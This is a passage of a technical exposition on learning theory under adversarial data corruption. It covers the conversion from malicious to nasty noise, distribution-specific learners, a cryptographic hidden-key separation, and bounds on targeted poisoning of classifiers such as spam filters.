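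With a test set of that size, selection can also work for a learner that fails half the time, whereas averaging cannot. The coupling lemma holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, including the probability that a run fails. With the same constants as before, 262 runs are enough for at least one to succeed except with probability 10⁻⁶, compared with 21 runs on clean data. Selection then finds a hypothesis within 2η of the successful one.

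A small test set is enough if its examples are drawn clean after the adversary has finished corrupting the training data. The hypotheses are already fixed by then, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each candidate as it does on clean data. Even if the adversary then reads the test set and corrupts a fraction η of it, this again adds at most 2η to the error of the selected hypothesis. A mail provider can get such a test set by using messages that arrive after its filters are trained. Setting aside part of a dataset that an attacker could already read and edit does not give the same protection.

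## When the adversary may delete examples as well as add them

A malicious adversary adds false examples to an otherwise fair sample. A nasty adversary can also choose which genuine examples to delete. With unlimited running time the difference matters little, because ERM handles both kinds of noise with error proportional to the noise rate η. For efficient learners, nobody knew how much it mattered until Blanc and colleagues proved that any efficient distribution-free learner for malicious noise can be converted into one for nasty noise at the same noise rate.

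Suppose a learner uses n examples and time T and, under malicious noise at rate η, reaches error ε with failure probability δ for every input distribution. The learner built from it reaches, under nasty noise at rate η, an error of

1.01 · (ε(1 − η) + η)

with failure probability 1.01δ. Its sample size and running time are polynomial in n, T, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and the number of bits in an input. The 1.01 stands for any constant above 1.

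At η = 0.05, an error of 6% under malicious noise becomes 10.7% under nasty noise, ignoring the factor 1.01. Most polynomial-time learners tolerate only noise rates far below ε, so their error increases much less. For example, a learner for conjunctions over 100 features that has 10% error at a malicious noise rate of 0.1% has 10.09% error under nasty noise at the same rate. With deterministic hypotheses, the error less than doubles, because a malicious-noise guarantee is possible only if ε(1 − η) is at least η.

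### Deletion as a change of distribution

The proof treats the adversary's power to delete examples separately from its power to see the sample before corrupting it. It begins with TV noise, where the adversary can delete examples but must choose its corruption before seeing the sample. The malicious-noise learner works in this setting unchanged, with the same number of examples but a weaker error guarantee.

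Let D be the true input distribution, c the target, and D′ the corrupted distribution, which lies within total variation distance η of the clean labelled distribution D_c. The argument has four premises:

1. D′ is a Huber mixture over a different clean distribution. Draw a clean example z and a corrupted example z′ together so that they differ with probability at most η. Choose an event E that has probability exactly η and occurs whenever they differ. If E does not occur, z′ equals z, so it is a genuine example with its true label. Let D_keep be the distribution of the inputs in those cases, and let O be the distribution of z′ when E occurs. Then D′ = (1 − η)(D_keep)_c + ηO.
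2. The learner tolerates Huber contamination at rate η, because a malicious adversary can imitate it.
3. The learner works on D_keep, because it works on every input distribution. The labels there still come from c, which belongs to the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis therefore has an error of at most ε on D_keep.
4. The true distribution is D = (1 − η)D_keep + ηD_lost, where D_lost is the distribution of the genuine inputs when E occurs. At worst the hypothesis mislabels all of D_lost. Its error on D is then at most (1 − η)ε + η.

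The learner doesn't need to identify D_keep or detect that examples are missing. Its training data look like a sample from D_keep to which the adversary has only added outliers. The third step fails for a fixed-distribution learner because such a learner's guarantee covers only D.

The event E can include examples that the adversary left alone. In the Welsh mail example, the adversary moves 4% of the probability and η is 5%, so E also includes ordinary mail with a total probability of 1%. O is then 80% replacements and 20% genuine messages. This does no harm, because an outlier distribution may contain genuine examples.

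### Two scores

Suppose 95% of exam candidates score 80 and 5% score 40, the pass mark is 40, and η = 0.05. The adversary reverses the label on every score of 40, so D′ gives probability 0.95 to a score of 80 marked "pass" and 0.05 to a score of 40 marked "fail".

E is the event that the candidate scored 40. D_keep then puts all its probability on a score of 80, and O puts all its probability on a score of 40 marked "fail". The learner would have received the same data if every candidate had scored 80 and a malicious adversary had inserted the failed 40s. Its guarantee for that situation ensures that it passes a score of 80, but does not cover a score of 40, which has probability zero under D_keep. ERM picks a pass mark above 40 and fails the candidates who scored 40, so its error is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = 5%.

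The bound allows more error than this, because the learner may also make mistakes on D_keep. For an example with both sources of error, suppose 10% of candidates score 40 and the adversary reverses the label on half of them at random. E is now the event that the adversary reversed the label, which again has probability 0.05. Scores of 40 make up 0.05/0.95 = 5.26% of the remaining genuine examples, and O again consists of failed 40s.

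D_keep is now the distribution used to prove the limit of η/(1 − η) for malicious noise. A hypothesis that fails a score of 40 has an error of 5.26% on D_keep and 100% on D_lost, so its total error is 0.95 × 5.26% + 5% = 10%. The hardest case for nasty noise is therefore the hardest case for malicious noise with another 5% of the same input deleted.

### From the corrupted distribution to the corrupted sample

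A nasty adversary sees the sample before acting, so the data it leaves need not look like independent draws from any D′. Running the learner on a random n of m examples removes this advantage at the cost of a small added failure probability β. The sample must grow to

m of order n⁴L²/β⁴,

where L is the logarithm of the number of possible labelled examples and is proportional to the number of bits in each. This is the subsampling theorem of Blanc and Valiant, which covers an adversary with a fixed budget. Moving to the random budget of standard nasty noise adds n/√m + n/m to the failure probability. With m this large, the addition is only about β²/(nL), or roughly one in a billion for n = 1,000, L = 70 and β = 0.01.

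If the failure probability is still too high, the learner can repeat the procedure on k blocks and average the hypotheses. Each block's learner has an expected error of at most ε(1 − η) + η + δ + β. Averaging adds another β and reduces the failure probability to any chosen δ′. The table gives the details, omitting constants from the sample sizes and running times.

| Setting | Contamination rate | Error | Failure probability | Examples | Running time |
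|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η | ε | δ | n | T |
| Huber contamination | η | ε | δ | n | T |
| TV noise | η | ε(1 − η) + η | δ | n | T |
| Fixed-rate nasty noise, with subsampling | η | ε(1 − η) + η | δ + β | m = n⁴L²/β⁴ | m + T |
| Nasty noise, with subsampling | η | ε(1 − η) + η | δ + β + n/√m + n/m | m | m + T |
| Nasty noise, with subsampling and averaging | η | ε(1 − η) + η + δ + 2β | δ′ | km, where k = ln(1/δ′)/β² | k(m + T) |

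The contamination rate stays at η throughout. Apart from the small terms in the last row, the added error comes entirely from the deleted part of D. Neither subsampling nor averaging uses the value of η, so the converted learner requires it only if the original learner did.

For a learner with n = 1,000, L = 70, ε = 6% and δ = 1%, at η = 5% and β = 1%, the numbers are as follows:

- Under TV noise the error is at most 10.7%, the failure probability is still 1%, and 1,000 examples are enough.
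- Under nasty noise with subsampling, the error bound is the same and the failure probability is about 2%, but the sample grows to about 5 × 10²³ before the unstated constant.
- Averaging about 650,000 such runs lowers the failure probability to one in a million. The error bound rises to 13.7% and the total sample to about 3 × 10²⁹.

At these settings, subsampling alone is more efficient than averaging if an added failure probability above roughly 0.04% is acceptable, and less efficient otherwise.

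The theorem with the factors of 1.01 combines the two routes. If δ is at least 0.005ε, Blanc and colleagues use subsampling alone with β = 0.01δ, which raises the failure probability by 1%. If δ is smaller, they use averaging. The extra δ in the error is then less than 0.005ε, and the two βs can be chosen to add at most another 0.005ε. The sample size therefore depends on log(1/δ) instead of a power of 1/δ.

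These samples are too large to collect, so the nasty-noise rows show only which problems are efficiently solvable in principle. The TV row, by contrast, requires no extra data or computation. Someone who already runs a distribution-free learner with a malicious-noise guarantee, and who suspects that a language detector discarded messages before training, can rely on the error bound ε(1 − η) + η without changing anything. The later steps are unnecessary in that case because the adversary never read the sample.

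### Why the extra error cannot be smaller

The conversion turns the lowest error possible under malicious noise into the lowest error possible under nasty noise. For deterministic hypotheses the malicious-noise limit is η/(1 − η), and

(1 − η) · η/(1 − η) + η = 2η,

which is the limit that Bshouty and colleagues proved for nasty noise. A general conversion that added noticeably less than η would turn ERM's error under malicious noise into one below that limit.

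Randomised hypotheses halve the malicious-noise limit to η/2, so the conversion gives η/2 + η = 3η/2. This matches the lower bound that Blanc proved for classes of large VC dimension, so the added η cannot be reduced for randomised hypotheses either. In his template example, D_lost is the deleted template, and the best learner gets all of it wrong. An adversary can therefore make the pessimistic assumption in the fourth premise true, even against randomised hypotheses.

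These lower bounds apply to learners that are already close to the malicious-noise limit. An efficient learner with 20% error at η = 0.05 converts to one with 24% error, and neither proof rules out a better conversion for that learner.

A direct analysis is preferable wherever one exists. ERM and Blanc's randomised learner reach errors of 2η and 3η/2 respectively without the conversion. Applying the conversion to the randomised learner would give the same error but require a far larger sample. At VC dimension 10 and an excess error of 1%, the sample would grow from about 100,000 examples to more than 10²⁰, ignoring constant factors.

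### What remains open for deterministic hypotheses

Subsampling runs the original learner once, so a deterministic learner stays deterministic, but the sample size grows as the fourth power of 1/β. With averaging, the sample size grows only with log(1/δ′), but the output is a randomised hypothesis even when every hypothesis in the average is deterministic. Blanc and colleagues leave open whether a general conversion can combine a deterministic output, an error of about ε(1 − η) + η, and a sample size that grows only with log(1/δ).

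The known ways around this reduce accuracy. A majority vote over the averaged hypotheses, or selection with a very large test set, can raise the error bound at η = 0.05 from 10% to 20%. Replacing the coin tosses with a fixed function of the input loses little accuracy, but only when no single input is common. The gap therefore matters for data with common inputs and for users who need failure to be very rare. Users who accept a failure probability of a few percent can use subsampling alone and keep the deterministic hypothesis.

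### Which learners the argument covers

The proof uses the malicious-noise guarantee only in the second premise, and only against Huber contamination, so it also works for a learner whose guarantee covers only Huber contamination. An efficient distribution-free learner for the weakest of Huber contamination, both kinds of malicious noise, TV noise and nasty noise therefore yields one for the strongest at the same rate, with at most about η more error.

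Agnostic noise also belongs in this group, as a special case of TV noise. The theorem therefore implies that, up to the extra error, any class that is easy to learn under malicious noise is also easy to learn when an adversary picks which labels to falsify, even though malicious noise does not include agnostic noise. For instance, a fast distribution-free learner for conjunctions that tolerated 1% malicious noise would also tolerate 1% adversarially chosen false labels, with an error at most about one percentage point higher, measured against the clean target.

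The third premise needs a guarantee only for D_keep, not for every distribution. D_keep gives weight only to inputs that D can produce, and at most 1/(1 − η) times the weight D gives them. The learner can therefore rely on any assumption about D that still holds after deletion. For example, if every input that D produces lies at least γ from the boundary of a halfspace, the same is true of D_keep. The same conversion therefore applies to Servedio's margin learner, which tolerates malicious noise at rate εγ/32.

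Deleting examples usually breaks assumptions about the shape of D. Shen's learner, which tolerates a constant malicious noise rate, requires the genuine inputs to form log-concave clusters. An adversary that deletes a few percent of a bell-shaped cluster near its centre leaves a hollow there, so the remaining distribution is no longer log-concave. The proof then gives no guarantee, though the learner might still succeed.

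### Rerunning and boosting under nasty noise

Before the theorem, two general methods for making learners tolerate malicious noise had no counterpart for nasty noise. One, due to Kearns and Li, is to rerun a learner designed for noise-free data until one of its samples is clean, then test the resulting hypotheses to choose among them. The other is smooth boosting.

Nasty noise causes problems at both stages of the rerunning method. If the adversary uses its budget on one kind of message, the samples with no corrupted examples are exactly those in which that kind did not occur, so they are not fair samples from D. The final test is also unreliable, because the adversary has seen the test examples and can tailor its corruption of the training examples to them.

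The conversion handles both problems if we treat the whole procedure, including the reruns and the test, as a single malicious-noise learner. After subsampling, the data look almost like independent draws from some distribution D′, so the test examples carry no information about how the adversary corrupted the training examples. The uncorrupted samples come from D_keep, and learning D_keep is enough.

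The result is that if an efficient noise-free learner reaches error ε/8 at least half the time, now with m denoting the number of examples it uses, then some efficient learner reaches error ε under nasty noise at a rate of order

min(ε, (log m)/m).

Lowering the target error slightly leaves room within ε for the extra error from the conversion. The method of Kearns and Li needs η to be at most an eighth of its target error. With a target error of 0.88ε, it tolerates η up to 0.11ε, and the converted error is at most 1.01 × (0.88ε + 0.11ε), just under ε.

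Without the theorem, the only general guarantee for nasty noise was that a learner succeeds when the rate is so far below 1/m that its sample probably contains no corruption. The theorem improves on this, but the number of examples it requires is a very large polynomial. The method in Kearns and Li's proof makes on the order of m² runs on m examples each, so it uses at least m³ examples, and raising that to the fourth power gives m¹². Still, the corollary shows that every class with an efficient noise-free learner also has an efficient learner for nasty noise at this rate. Kearns and Li's two malicious-noise rates for conjunctions, one from reruns and one from the greedy learner, also carry over to nasty noise.

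Blanc and colleagues apply the conversion to the learner produced by smooth boosting. The rate it tolerates stays of order η₀ε, where η₀ is the rate that the weak learner tolerates. The weak learner still needs to tolerate only malicious noise, so existing weak learners can be used unchanged.

Converting after boosting, rather than before, keeps the added error small. Suppose a weak learner has an error of 40% and tolerates 20% malicious noise. Converting it directly would give an error of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 52%, which is worse than guessing and useless to a boosting algorithm. The boosted learner tolerates a much lower noise rate. With a target error of 10%, that rate is of order 2% for this weak learner, and in practice lower because of constants, so the conversion adds less than two percentage points.

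The weak learner's failure probability per round, δ, must also be small, because boosting fails if the weak learner fails in any round. If each of 2,100 rounds fails with probability at most one in a million, the whole run fails with probability at most about 0.2%. Making δ this small adds little running time, because the weak learner's running time grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Averaging the converted learner can reduce the overall failure probability further.

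## What changes when the input distribution is known

The conversion from malicious to nasty noise works because a distribution-free learner also succeeds on whatever distribution remains after the deletions. Many efficient noise-tolerant learners succeed only on one input distribution D, or on one family of distributions, but can tolerate far more noise. A malicious-noise guarantee for a single D may fail once the adversary can delete examples, and for some classes no efficient learner can achieve the same guarantee against this adversary.

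### Halfspaces with well-behaved inputs

Knowing D can help an efficient learner of halfspaces tolerate more corruption. With n features and an arbitrary D, the rerunning method tolerates a corruption rate of about ε/n. If D is log-concave, an efficient learner can tolerate a rate proportional to ε, regardless of n.

The first results of this kind required a very small noise rate, such as a 2009 algorithm that *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* describes. In 2017, Awasthi, Balcan and Long reached a rate proportional to ε with a technique called localization:

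1. Start with a rough halfspace.
2. Keep only the examples in a band around its boundary, and reduce the weight of outliers among them.
3. Minimise a convex loss on these examples to find a better halfspace close to the current one.
4. Narrow the band by a constant factor and repeat.

Under a log-concave distribution, a nearly correct halfspace makes most of its mistakes close to its boundary, so the learner loses little by training only on a band around its current boundary and narrowing the band each round. The last band contains a fraction of order ε of the genuine inputs, and the adversary can put all its examples there, so the genuine ones dominate only if the noise rate η is a small fraction of ε. For an arbitrary D, a band might contain nearly all the inputs or none of them, and the argument fails.

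Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart then gave learners for nasty noise in 2018. The learners' error is of order η for a halfspace with Gaussian inputs, but much worse for more complex classes. The table shows progress since then on intersections of k halfspaces, which accept an input only if all k halfspaces do. It omits logarithmic factors.

| Year | Error with Gaussian inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
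| 2018 | Order k^(4/11) · η^(1/11), plus ε | (nk/ε)^O(1) + (k/ε)^O(k²) |
| 2024 | 4η + ε | n^O(k⁶/ε⁴) |
| 2025 | 2η + ε | n^O(log k/ε⁸) |

Ignoring constants, the 2018 learner needs a noise rate below one in a trillion to reach 10% error with two halfspaces. The 2025 result by Klivans and colleagues achieves the lowest error possible for deterministic hypotheses. It covers every class in which low-degree polynomials approximate each concept well on D, provided that such polynomials rarely take values far above their average. Gaussian distributions, log-concave distributions and independent random bits all satisfy this condition.

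The starting point is polynomial regression, which writes the labels as +1 and −1, finds the polynomial with the smallest average absolute error on them, and applies a threshold to it. False labels do limited harm because each adds only a bounded amount to the error. False inputs can do unlimited harm, since a polynomial takes enormous values far from the origin and a single planted example there can ruin the fit. Klivans and colleagues therefore filter the data first, using an unlabelled reference sample from D:

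1. Search for a low-degree polynomial that is small on average over the reference sample but has a large total over the received inputs.
2. If there is none, stop.
3. Otherwise, discard the received inputs on which the polynomial is most extreme. Set the cut-off so that such inputs are at least R times as common in the received data as in the reference sample.
4. Go back to step 1.

Apart from a small allowance, at most one in R of the discarded inputs is genuine. The remaining outliers cannot have extreme values too often, so they do little more harm than false labels. Before this result, researchers widely believed that approximation by low-degree polynomials protected a learner only against label noise.

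Reaching this accuracy for a single halfspace takes time n^k, where k is of order 1/ε⁸, or roughly 100 million at ε = 0.1. This is polynomial in n for any fixed ε, but the algorithm is too slow to run. Learners based on localization are much faster because they allow an error of several times η.

The filter also works when the adversary adds more examples than there are genuine ones, as long as it deletes none. Suppose it adds 1,000 examples to 1,000 genuine ones, and the best concept in the class disagrees with 50 of the 2,000. The learner's error is then at most 50/1,000 = 5%, plus ε, because at worst all 50 disagreements fall on genuine examples. This guarantee needs two polynomials for each concept, one always above it and one always below, that are close to each other on average. This requirement is stricter than having good approximating polynomials. Monotone functions of n bits, in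 which turning a 0 into a 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0, have good approximating polynomials, but learning them under heavy contamination takes exponentially many examples.

A learner may not need to know D exactly. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) gives a polynomial-time learner whose error under label noise is within a constant factor of the best halfspace's. It works for every log-concave distribution that is not confined to a lower-dimensional space. The boundary does not have to pass through the origin, and the learner does not need to know the density of D or the share of the rarer label. In the same setting, the learner of Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart has error on the order of the square root of the noise rate, so if 1% of labels are false, its error could be around 10%.

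### Why the change-of-distribution argument fails

Suppose every exam score from 0 to 100 is equally likely and η = 0.05. A learner that knows this first checks whether every five-point interval contains at least 90% of its expected number of examples. If so, it runs ERM; otherwise, it labels every score by coin toss.

In a large sample, a malicious adversary cannot trigger the coin tosses, because about 95% of the genuine examples survive in every stretch of scores. The learner therefore has the same guarantee as ERM under malicious noise. A nasty adversary can raise the learner's error to 50% by deleting every score between 40 and 45.

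The change-of-distribution argument needs a learner that also succeeds on the remaining scores, which have a gap between 40 and 45, but this learner is guaranteed to succeed only on evenly distributed scores.

Dropping the check fixes this learner, because ERM alone tolerates nasty noise. But if a class has no fast ERM algorithm, its efficient learner may unavoidably depend on D.

### A class with a hidden key

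Blanc and colleagues proved that some classes have no such repair, if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them. For any ratio r, however large, there are a concept class and a rate η with the following properties when the inputs are uniformly distributed:

- Under malicious noise at rate η, an efficient learner reaches high accuracy.
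- Under nasty noise at rate η/r, no efficient learner reaches an accuracy of even 51%.

Each concept in the class contains a secret key, and the inputs are divided into two parts. In a version with convenient numbers, one part, the key side, contains 2% of the inputs, divided into 1,000 equal blocks. All inputs in a block have the same label, 0 or 1, and the 1,000 labels form a codeword from an error-correcting code. Each codeword has at most ten 1s.

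The other 98% of inputs form the value side, where a pseudorandom function produces the labels. Anyone with the key can compute the labels easily, but without it no efficient algorithm can predict them noticeably better than random guessing. The key comes from the codeword, so the learner has to read the codeword from the key side.

In a sample of 10 million examples, each block receives about 200. The two adversaries can change the labels in a block as follows.

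| Data | Block whose bit is 0 | Block whose bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 200 zeros | 200 ones |
| Malicious noise, if the adversary attacks the block | 200 zeros, 200 false ones | 200 ones, 200 false zeros |
| Nasty noise | 200 zeros | 200 zeros |

A nasty adversary flips the labels in the blocks whose bit is 1, of which there are at most ten. This takes at most 2,000 corruptions, a rate of 0.02%, and leaves only zeros on the key side whatever the codeword was. At best, the learner then correctly classifies the 2% of inputs on the key side and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 51%.

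A malicious adversary cannot remove the true labels, so about 200 of them remain in every block. The learner knows this because it knows D. If only one label appears about 200 times, the learner records that bit, and if both do, it records a question mark. The adversary can therefore erase a bit with about 200 corrupted examples, but it cannot make the learner record a wrong bit.

Erasures are much easier to correct than undetected flips. Blanc and colleagues build the code by taking a random linear code and discarding every codeword with too many 1s. For long codewords in which a fraction p of the bits may be 1, the learner can correct erasures of up to nearly a fraction H(p) of the bits, where

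H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 0.01 this is about 0.08, or 80 of the 1,000 blocks. Erasing 80 blocks takes 16,000 examples, so the learner tolerates a malicious noise rate of almost 0.16%, eight times the rate at which nasty noise defeats every efficient learner.

Correcting the erasures gives a short list of possible codewords. Running hypothesis selection on this list with the whole sample, including the value side, then gives an error of at most about 4η + ε, or 0.64% plus ε.

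The large ratio requires the list. Two codewords with at most ten 1s each differ in at most 20 places, and an adversary can make them indistinguishable by erasing those bits. A learner that had to recover a single codeword from the key side alone could therefore never tolerate more than twice as many erasures as flips.

A pseudorandom function needs a uniformly random key, but a codeword with very few 1s is far from uniform. Each target therefore also includes a short random seed, and a seeded extractor combines the codeword and the seed into a nearly uniform key. The seed is so short that the learner can try every possible value.

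The 51% limit on accuracy depends on the size of the key side. The parameters in the published proof put about half of the inputs there, which by the same calculation limits accuracy only to about 75%. Shrinking the key side to 2% of inputs lowers the limit to 51% and barely changes the ratio between the two noise rates, because both rates shrink with it.

The result is consistent with the equivalence for distribution-free learners because this class has no efficient distribution-free learner, even on clean data. If D puts all its weight on the value side, the learner sees only pseudorandom labels, not the key.

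### Ignoring contradictory examples

The learner for the hidden-key class treats conflicting labels as evidence of tampering. Many learners make no use of such evidence. Blanc and colleagues define an algorithm that ignores contradictory examples (ICE) as one that works in two stages:

1. While the sample contains the same input with both labels, remove one example with each label.
2. Run some learning algorithm on what is left.

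If a sample contains the score 40 twice as a pass and once as a fail, the first stage leaves a single pass. It has no effect on clean data.

ERM behaves this way without an explicit first stage. Every concept disagrees with exactly one member of a contradictory pair, so the pair adds one mistake to every concept's count and the ranking of concepts stays the same. Learners that use only estimates of averages of g(x)·y, with labels y of +1 and −1, also behave this way, because a contradictory pair adds g(x) − g(x) = 0 to the sum.

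Cancellation gives a malicious adversary a way to delete examples. Suppose the genuine sample contains four exam scores and the pass mark is 40.

| Sample | Examples |
|---|---|
| Genuine | 35 fail, 40 pass, 55 pass, 80 pass |
| Nasty adversary changes one example | 35 fail, 42 fail, 55 pass, 80 pass |
| Malicious adversary adds two examples | 35 fail, 40 pass, 40 fail, 42 fail, 55 pass, 80 pass |
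| The same sample after cancellation | 35 fail, 42 fail, 55 pass, 80 pass |

The false "40 fail" cancels the genuine "40 pass", leaving the ICE learner with exactly the sample that the nasty adversary produced. The malicious adversary needed two corruptions to do this, one to delete and one to add, while the nasty adversary needed only one.

For any fixed input distribution D and any constant κ below 1/2, if an efficient ICE learner reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate η, then some efficient learner reaches error 1.02ε under nasty noise at rate κη. The new learner needs a polynomially larger sample, partly because it must first subsample to withstand an adversary that has seen all the data.

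For example, take 100,000 examples with η = 0.05 and κ = 0.49. The malicious adversary controls about 5,000 examples, and 95,000 genuine ones remain. A nasty adversary at rate 0.0245 would change about 2,330 of those 95,000. The malicious adversary can imitate it in three steps:

1. Use 2,330 examples to cancel the genuine examples that the nasty adversary would replace.
2. Use another 2,330 to add the replacements.
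3. Spend the last 340 on 170 pairs that cancel each other.

After cancellation, the learner has the 95,000 examples that the nasty adversary would have produced. The number of nasty corruptions varies by about 48 from sample to sample, so it very rarely exceeds the 2,500 that the malicious adversary can imitate. κ must be strictly below 1/2 to leave this margin.

When the input distribution is known, the conversion halves the noise rate the learner tolerates but hardly changes its error, whereas the distribution-free conversion keeps the noise rate and adds up to η to the error. If a learner's error is proportional to η at every noise rate, the converted learner's error under nasty noise is also proportional to η, with a constant about twice as large.

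Blanc and colleagues also proved that the factor of two is the best possible, again assuming one-way functions. For any κ above 1/2, they construct a class, also with a hidden key, that an ICE learner can learn under malicious noise at rate η but that no efficient learner can learn under nasty noise at rate κη. With η = 1% and κ = 0.6, the key side makes up 1.1% of the inputs. A nasty adversary can make half of the key-side examples contradict the other half by corrupting 0.55% of the sample, which is within its 0.6% limit, and the key-side labels then carry no information.

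Under malicious noise at 1%, genuine key-side examples make up 1.09% of the sample, slightly more than the adversary can add. But a majority vote in each block would fail, because the adversary could narrowly outvote the true label in about 92% of the blocks. The learner instead chooses each bit at random, with a probability that depends on how many examples remain in the block after cancellation. If none remain, it tosses a coin. To force a wrong bit, the adversary then needs twice as many false examples as there are genuine ones, so it can make at most about 46% of the bits wrong on average. The construction's code can correct any fraction of flips up to nearly one half, and selecting among the resulting candidates keeps the error to about 8η + ε.

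### How much the separation matters in practice

Blanc and colleagues call their separating class artificial and leave open whether contradictions ever help with a natural one. The result of Klivans and colleagues suggests that large gaps are uncommon. For a target error of 10%, no deterministic learner can tolerate malicious noise above 9.1%. Any class with suitable polynomials under the input distribution can be learned with nasty noise at almost 5%, in polynomial time for a fixed target error. In these cases, the tolerable rate of malicious noise is therefore at most about twice that of nasty noise.

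A large ratio in the hidden-key class also requires an extremely low noise rate, because the ratio is about H(p)/p, which grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. A ratio of 100 requires p to be around 2 × 10⁻³⁰, and with a key side of 2%, the nasty adversary would corrupt one example in 10³¹. The theorem rules out a general conversion for fixed-distribution learners, but no dataset is large enough to show a ratio of 100 in this class.

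Another objection is that neither setting matches practice, since real inputs do not follow an arbitrary distribution and nobody knows their distribution exactly. Servedio justifies the arbitrary D by noting that little may be known about where a learner will have to work. Jabbari, Holte and Zilles, in *PAC-Learning with General Class Noise Models*, consider the requirement to learn under every D too strict for realistic settings and ask whether it is the reason some kinds of noise are impossible to handle.

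Jabbari and colleagues study labels that are less reliable near the decision boundary. In one model, the chance that an input is labelled "pass" equals the share of passes among the inputs within a fixed distance of it. If the pass mark is 40, the distance is two marks and all scores are equally likely, a score of 41 is labelled a fail a quarter of the time. Some classes of finite VC dimension are not learnable under such noise if D can be any distribution, because two different concepts may produce the same noisy labels. Jabbari and colleagues then allow only distributions under which few inputs have a close neighbour with the opposite label. Linear separators become learnable, although the guaranteed error cannot go below the share of inputs that have such a neighbour.

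Assuming that D belongs to a family of distributions is often more plausible than assuming a single known D, but the assumption can still be wrong, and corrupted data make it hard to check. Testable learning algorithms address this by either outputting a classifier with a certified error or reporting that the data violate the assumption. An algorithm that rejected data for every slight deviation would be useless under contamination. Klivans and colleagues therefore study a tolerant version that must accept whenever the inputs are close to the expected distribution, and they give the first efficient such algorithms for combinations of halfspaces under any fixed log-concave distribution.

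Clean unlabelled data are the most practical substitute for knowing D. They supply the reference sample for the filter, and they are enough to lower the error of Blanc's randomised hypotheses under nasty noise from 3η/2 to η. They do not help with the hidden-key class, where the learner already knows D exactly and the nasty adversary changes only labels. One trusted label from each of the 1,000 blocks would give the learner the whole codeword, which 10 million examples with 0.02% of their labels reversed do not reveal.

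## Attacks aimed at one particular test input

Every guarantee so far limits the error averaged over inputs from D, but an adversary may care about only one input. For example, a company may want a spam filter to let its newsletter through and not care about other mail. If the newsletter makes up 0.01% of mail, a filter with an average error of 0.2% can misclassify it every time.

A model with low average error on D can also have been trained to respond to a trigger, a word or pattern that an attacker plants in training examples so that the model misbehaves whenever an input contains it. If genuine inputs almost never contain the trigger, the misbehaviour adds almost nothing to the error on D.

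### The adversary sees the test input first

Let S be a clean sample of n examples, let S′ be any sample that differs from S in at most ηn places, and let h_S′ be the hypothesis the learner outputs when trained on S′. The table compares the usual guarantee against a fixed-rate nasty adversary with the guarantee against an adversary that also knows the test input x.

| Guarantee | Condition | Order of events |
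|---|---|---|
| Average error | mean over S of [largest over S′ of Pr over x of [h_S′(x) ≠ c(x)]] ≤ ε | clean sample, corruption, test input |
| Targeted error | mean over S of [Pr over x of [h_S′(x) ≠ c(x) for some S′]] ≤ ε | clean sample, test input, corruption |

Targeted error is never smaller than average error, because the adversary can prepare a different corrupted training sample for each test input x, whereas a single corrupted sample has to cause all the mistakes counted in average error.

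The share of test inputs open to a targeted attack can be much larger than η. Suppose a spam filter sorts mail by template and there are 100 templates, so d = 100. One template makes up 82.18% of mail and each of the others 0.18%. With a million training messages and η = 0.001, the adversary can change 1,000 messages. Each rare template appears about 1,800 times in the sample, so if the adversary reverses 1,000 of its labels, only about 800 correct ones remain and ERM learns the false label. The adversary can do this to any one of the 99 rare templates, which together make up 17.82% of mail.

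An adversary that must act before the next message arrives can do this to only one template, which gives an error of 0.18%. An adversary that knows the next message can attack whichever rare template that message uses. The filter then errs on every message from a rare template, and these messages make up 17.8% of mail.

Replacing ERM has limited benefit. If the adversary flips half the labels on the template it is attacking, the data look the same whether or not that template is spam. Any learner is then wrong about half the time on average over the possible targets, which gives an error of 8.9%.

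### An error that grows with the VC dimension

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that the best targeted error is proportional to ηd when a concept in the class labels all the clean data. One learner has a targeted error of at most 42ηd for every input distribution and every sample of at least 1/η examples. For any non-trivial class, there is a distribution on which every learner has a targeted error of at least ηd/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller.

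The corresponding limit for average error, which is 2η for deterministic hypotheses under nasty noise, does not depend on the VC dimension d. At d = 100 and η = 0.001, that limit is 0.2%, whereas ηd is 10%. The constants in the proofs are too loose to confirm the 10% figure, since they give a lower bound of 0.3% and a vacuous upper bound of 420%. The template example shows that an error of 8.9% is unavoidable for at least one distribution.

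Hanneke and colleagues obtain the upper bound by splitting the data and taking a vote:

1. Split the sample into about 7ηn blocks of about 1/(7η) examples each.
2. Train a classifier on each block with the one-inclusion graph learner, whose expected error on b clean examples is at most d/(b + 1).
3. Label each new input by a majority vote of the classifiers.

The adversary changes at most ηn examples, and each one affects only the block that contains it, so the adversary controls at most about a seventh of the votes, or a sixth after rounding. On clean data, the expected share of wrong votes on a random test input is at most 7ηd, so by Markov's inequality this share reaches one sixth with probability at most 42ηd. Otherwise, fewer than a third of the votes are wrong even after the attack, so the majority is right. This argument covers every S′ at once, so it holds even though the adversary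 chooses S′ after seeing x.

With a million examples and η = 0.001, there are 7,000 blocks of about 143 examples. For pass marks, where d = 1, the vote has a targeted error of at most 4.2%. For d = 100, 143 examples are too few to learn much from, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Larger blocks would give better classifiers but fewer votes, so the adversary could corrupt a larger share of the votes.

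The attack of Larsen and colleagues on the one-inclusion graph learner has little effect here because most blocks contain no data from the adversary. Blanc used randomisation to halve the average error under malicious noise, but it can improve the targeted error by at most a constant factor, since the lower bound of Hanneke and colleagues also applies to randomised learners.

### When the clean labels disagree with each other

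Randomisation matters much more if the genuine labels vary. Suppose about half the recipients of a newsletter report it as spam, so any fixed label is wrong for about half of them. A deterministic filter has to switch from "legitimate" to "spam" at some share of reports. If the true share is at that switching point, an adversary that knows what the next recipient will say can change a few reports to make the filter give the opposite answer, so the filter is wrong nearly every time. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an adversary can force any deterministic learner to at least about twice the error of the best concept.

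A filter can avoid this by switching gradually. At η = 0.001, it could raise the probability of "spam" steadily from 0 to 1 as the share of reports rises from 46.8% to 53.2%. Changing 0.1% of the reports moves that probability by only about 1.6 percentage points, and the hedging adds at most 0.8 points of error. A narrower range would reduce the error from hedging but give the adversary more influence. The two effects balance when the range's width is of order √η.

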